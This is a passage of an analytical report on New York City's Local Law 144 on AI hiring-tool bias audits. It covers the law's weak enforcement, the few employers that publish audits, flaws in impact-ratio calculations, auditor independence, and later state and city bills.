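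DCI points out that the law sets no standard of expertise for auditors, so in theory anyone the independence rule does not exclude can claim to be one. Gadomski told SHRM there was already "a lot of snake oil" in the business.

The experts SHRM interviewed advised employers to check with their lawyers that an auditor has no financial interest in the company it audits and does not sell AI products of its own. Credo AI might not meet the second condition, depending on what counts as an AI product. Lens was software for testing AI, not a rival hiring model, but by September 2026 Credo AI's products included an AI assistant for governance work.

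Advisers disagree about what an auditor needs to know. Shaddox wanted expertise in AI, data analysis and the relevant regulations. DCI argued that AI expertise has "no meaningful relevance" to New York bias audits, and that auditors need experience in employment law and in measuring disparate impact. It recommended industrial and organisational psychologists, whom it employs, so it has a commercial reason to take this view. But it is right that calculating the city's ratios requires no knowledge of how a model works, though finding out why a model produces a bad ratio often does.

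DCI also warned that a poorly planned audit can create legal risk for the employer that publishes it. The required tables let anyone calculate whether a difference is statistically significant, and in very large samples even small differences usually are. If a tool selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,000 of 100,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.98, but the one-percentage-point gap is more than four standard errors. A rejected applicant's lawyer could cite that result even though the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule.

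## How the law has worked, and what that says about her view

Civil rights groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology think Local Law 144 is too narrow. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the law's auditors, also analysed the 46 public comments that DCWP received in January 2023. In those comments, civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare their own tools exempt. One local coalition opposed the law outright because it does not cover software that assigns work or disciplines staff.

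Business groups find the law confusing or unworkable. Vendors and hiring platforms told DCWP the law was too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted to use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. DCWP kept the independent auditor requirement, but it also kept the phrase "substantially assist".

Supporters such as Julia Stoyanovich say that regulators learn to regulate AI only by doing it. An interviewee in *Auditing Work* compared the law to the first pancake of a batch, which always comes out badly but improves the ones after it.

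### Do employers disclose?

Few employers have published audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies in September 2023, two months after enforcement began, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

*Null Compliance* describes a more systematic search, done about five months after enforcement began. The researchers had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice about the use of an AEDT. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

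The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an AEDT, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Or it might not have heard of the law, or might have an audit that it decided not to publish. Only the employer knows which of these is true, and candidates have no formal way to challenge its decision that the law does not cover its tool. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

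The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. The 18 audits would mean a rate of 90% if only 20 employers used one, but 9% if 200 did.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad impact ratio might rationally risk a fine rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use.

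A later study, *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits, but not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who presented it at the FAccT conference in June 2025, looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

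The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found follow-up audits from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed a new audit.

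### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had not been a significant number of complaints.

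In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Complaints were lacking partly because many would never have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of them went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The website did not explain how to complain about an AEDT either. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main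 findings.

The Comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several.

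All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not test employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations are likely. DCWP, which had hardly looked for non-compliance, told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence that it was widespread.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did. Such investigations matter because complaints are a poor way to catch an employer that hides its use of an AEDT. If an employer posts no audit and sends no notice, applicants have no reason to think that software rejected them.

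DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to:

- explain how to file a complaint, train its staff and track each case;
- consult the technology office and review audits more carefully;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year;
- use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

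A month later, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, made Sam Levine the department's commissioner. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the department's early cases under Levine, including a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases concerns a hiring algorithm.

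AI has since become a higher priority for the department. Levine's strategy for regulating it relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* said the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. It is unclear whether DCWP has kept its promises to the Comptroller or reconsidered the recommendations it rejected.

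Singh did not foresee most of this. Her June 2022 letter commented on a rule about fines, but the seven gaps it lists do not include weak enforcement or employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The search for audits does support one of her lesser points, that employers and vendors should keep a fuller record of their results. If they had to, the results of an old audit would stay on record after a new one.

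The small number of employers that publish audits is a bigger problem for her argument that disclosure produces benchmarks, because those employers are probably not typical. New York requires disclosure, but in practice it has been close to voluntary. Suppose five résumé screeners have an average impact ratio of 0.90 for women and five others average 0.72. If only the first five are published, a customer will think 0.90 is normal, when the average for all ten is 0.81.

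### Do the audits measure bias?

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, each for a particular tool and job, and combined the results into one dataset. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio is below 0.80. All of these low ratios are for race or for race and sex combined.

*Null Compliance* reported that nearly all impact ratios were above 0.80. Many audits could still include at least one lower ratio, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

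More importantly, the ratios may be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the calculation left out applicants whose race or sex was missing, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those it included.

The earlier example shows how much this can matter. The tool advanced 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 170 of 500 women (34%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If it also rejected 200 applicants who did not give their sex, the published ratio would still be 0.85. But if all 200 were women, the tool advanced 170 of 700 women, or 24.3%, and the ratio including them is 0.61. If all 200 were men, it advanced 33.3% of men, slightly less than the 34% of women.

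The tool would fail the four-fifths rule even if only 90 of the missing applicants were women and 110 were men, because the ratio would be just under 0.80.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to it, and worked out the group's selection rate if the tool had rejected all these people and if it had selected them all, keeping the other groups' rates the same. Under these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.80.

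That is a worst case, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a failure, not how many tools are biased.

Auditors could reduce the uncertainty without learning anyone's race or sex by publishing the selection rate for applicants with missing information, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If a tool advanced 76 of the 200 unknown applicants in the example, the same 38% as everyone else, there would be less reason to worry than if it rejected them all.

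#### Pooled data and test data

Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to contain results from the same analyses. This may be lawful, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's report may learn little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

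Pooling also hides differences between jobs, as O'Sullivan warned before the rules were final. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) makes the same criticism of the city's guidance, whose example appears to merge data from different jobs and even employers. It points out that existing employment standards measure the effect on each position, and recommends doing the same for algorithms.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, and some of that data was useless. One auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough fake applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1.00, however biased the real tool is. Another audit's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

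#### Metrics unlike real use

The required ratio for scoring tools is based on the median score, but employers don't usually use the median as their cut-off, and they set different cut-offs for the same tool. The ratio can therefore miss disparities that applicants face. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the impact ratio. The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can be above 1.00. Yet 54% of the audits have at least one ratio above 1.00, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. That choice changes the other groups' ratios. If a tool selects 60% of a small group, 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67. If the auditor ignores the small group when choosing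 the comparison, the ratio rises to 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule.

These findings support Singh's main criticism, that the law did not properly define a bias audit. DCWP's rules did settle the formula, but that turned out to be the easier part of the definition. She was also right that auditors would do little more than the law required. Nearly every audit covered only the groups the city had listed, so almost none covered age or disability, which she had asked the city to add. The findings also support her point that auditors need demographic data, although a right to the employer's records would not help when applicants never gave the information.

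Her claim that a check against the four-fifths rule would "add no value" has held up less well. Of the sets of results with a ratio below 0.80, 41% showed a group of non-white applicants falling that far behind a group of white applicants. A regulator could treat such a gap as a reason to investigate.

The dataset is the closest thing yet to the benchmark Singh wanted, but it came from outside researchers, and customers cannot use it to compare products with much confidence. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor improved its tool or because the auditor used different data.

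### Can auditors hold anyone to account?

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well.

They did not agree on what an auditor is. The researchers found four kinds of service:

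- preparing a company for an audit, for example by organising its data;
- conducting the audit and writing the report;
- advising the company on how to reduce bias;
- certifying that someone else conducted an audit properly.

Some firms offered several of these. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others saw no conflict, and one argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Two rejected the title of auditor and found that audit preparation and similar work paid better than audits.

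Some employers had another of their departments conduct the audit, arguing that it was independent. The final rules forbid this, but DCWP does not approve auditors, so nobody would necessarily have stopped them.

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit, because the vendor usually controls the tool and much of its data. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes kept auditors from seeing what they needed. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for a proper audit.

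Auditors who did get the data had few rules for choosing what to include. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". Some auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although DCWP had banned this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), write more generally that the city leaves auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

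Even an honest auditor with complete data has little power, because the employer can ignore the result. The employer could ask the vendor to fix the tool, but Local Law 144 does not require the vendor to do anything. One interviewee noted that a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit, but another thought the burden of proof would be impossible to meet.

The law had some useful effects inside companies. One auditor found that clients who had never thought much about the risks of AI began to document their systems and discuss them. Some clients that had been reluctant to share data became fully open once the first results showed a problem. These are the auditors' own accounts, and they do not show that any applicant was treated more fairly as a result.

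Singh's letter was perceptive about auditor independence. Among other things, she asked whether a firm could combine audits with advice, and auditors were still arguing about that after the final rules came out. Credo AI's own work for AdeptID, which combined software, advice and a review, falls in the disputed area. The interviews also support her warning that an auditor might not be able to get what it needed from both the vendor and the employer.

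Her seven points do not include the employer's freedom to ignore a bad result. Her later argument to Congress offers a possible remedy, since standards developed from disclosure could eventually set a limit. That had not happened in New York by the time of the interviews. Auditors used their own codes of practice or borrowed from general assurance standards, and the published audits had not given them a common standard.

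### Later bills

The New York AI Act, a bill introduced in the State Senate in January 2025, would require independent audits, as the city's law does, but it would also cover high-risk AI systems well beyond hiring, put duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their products, and let people sue over violations. The duties on developers would address the auditors' complaint that vendors have no obligation to cooperate. The bill did not become law in 2025. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level* describes the state's first attempt to build on the city's law as a failure but notes that many expect the state to try again.

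Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), but it also covers "algorithmic tools", a separate category in the city's code. If the study covers both categories, it could examine some of the software that employers have been able to place outside Local Law 144.
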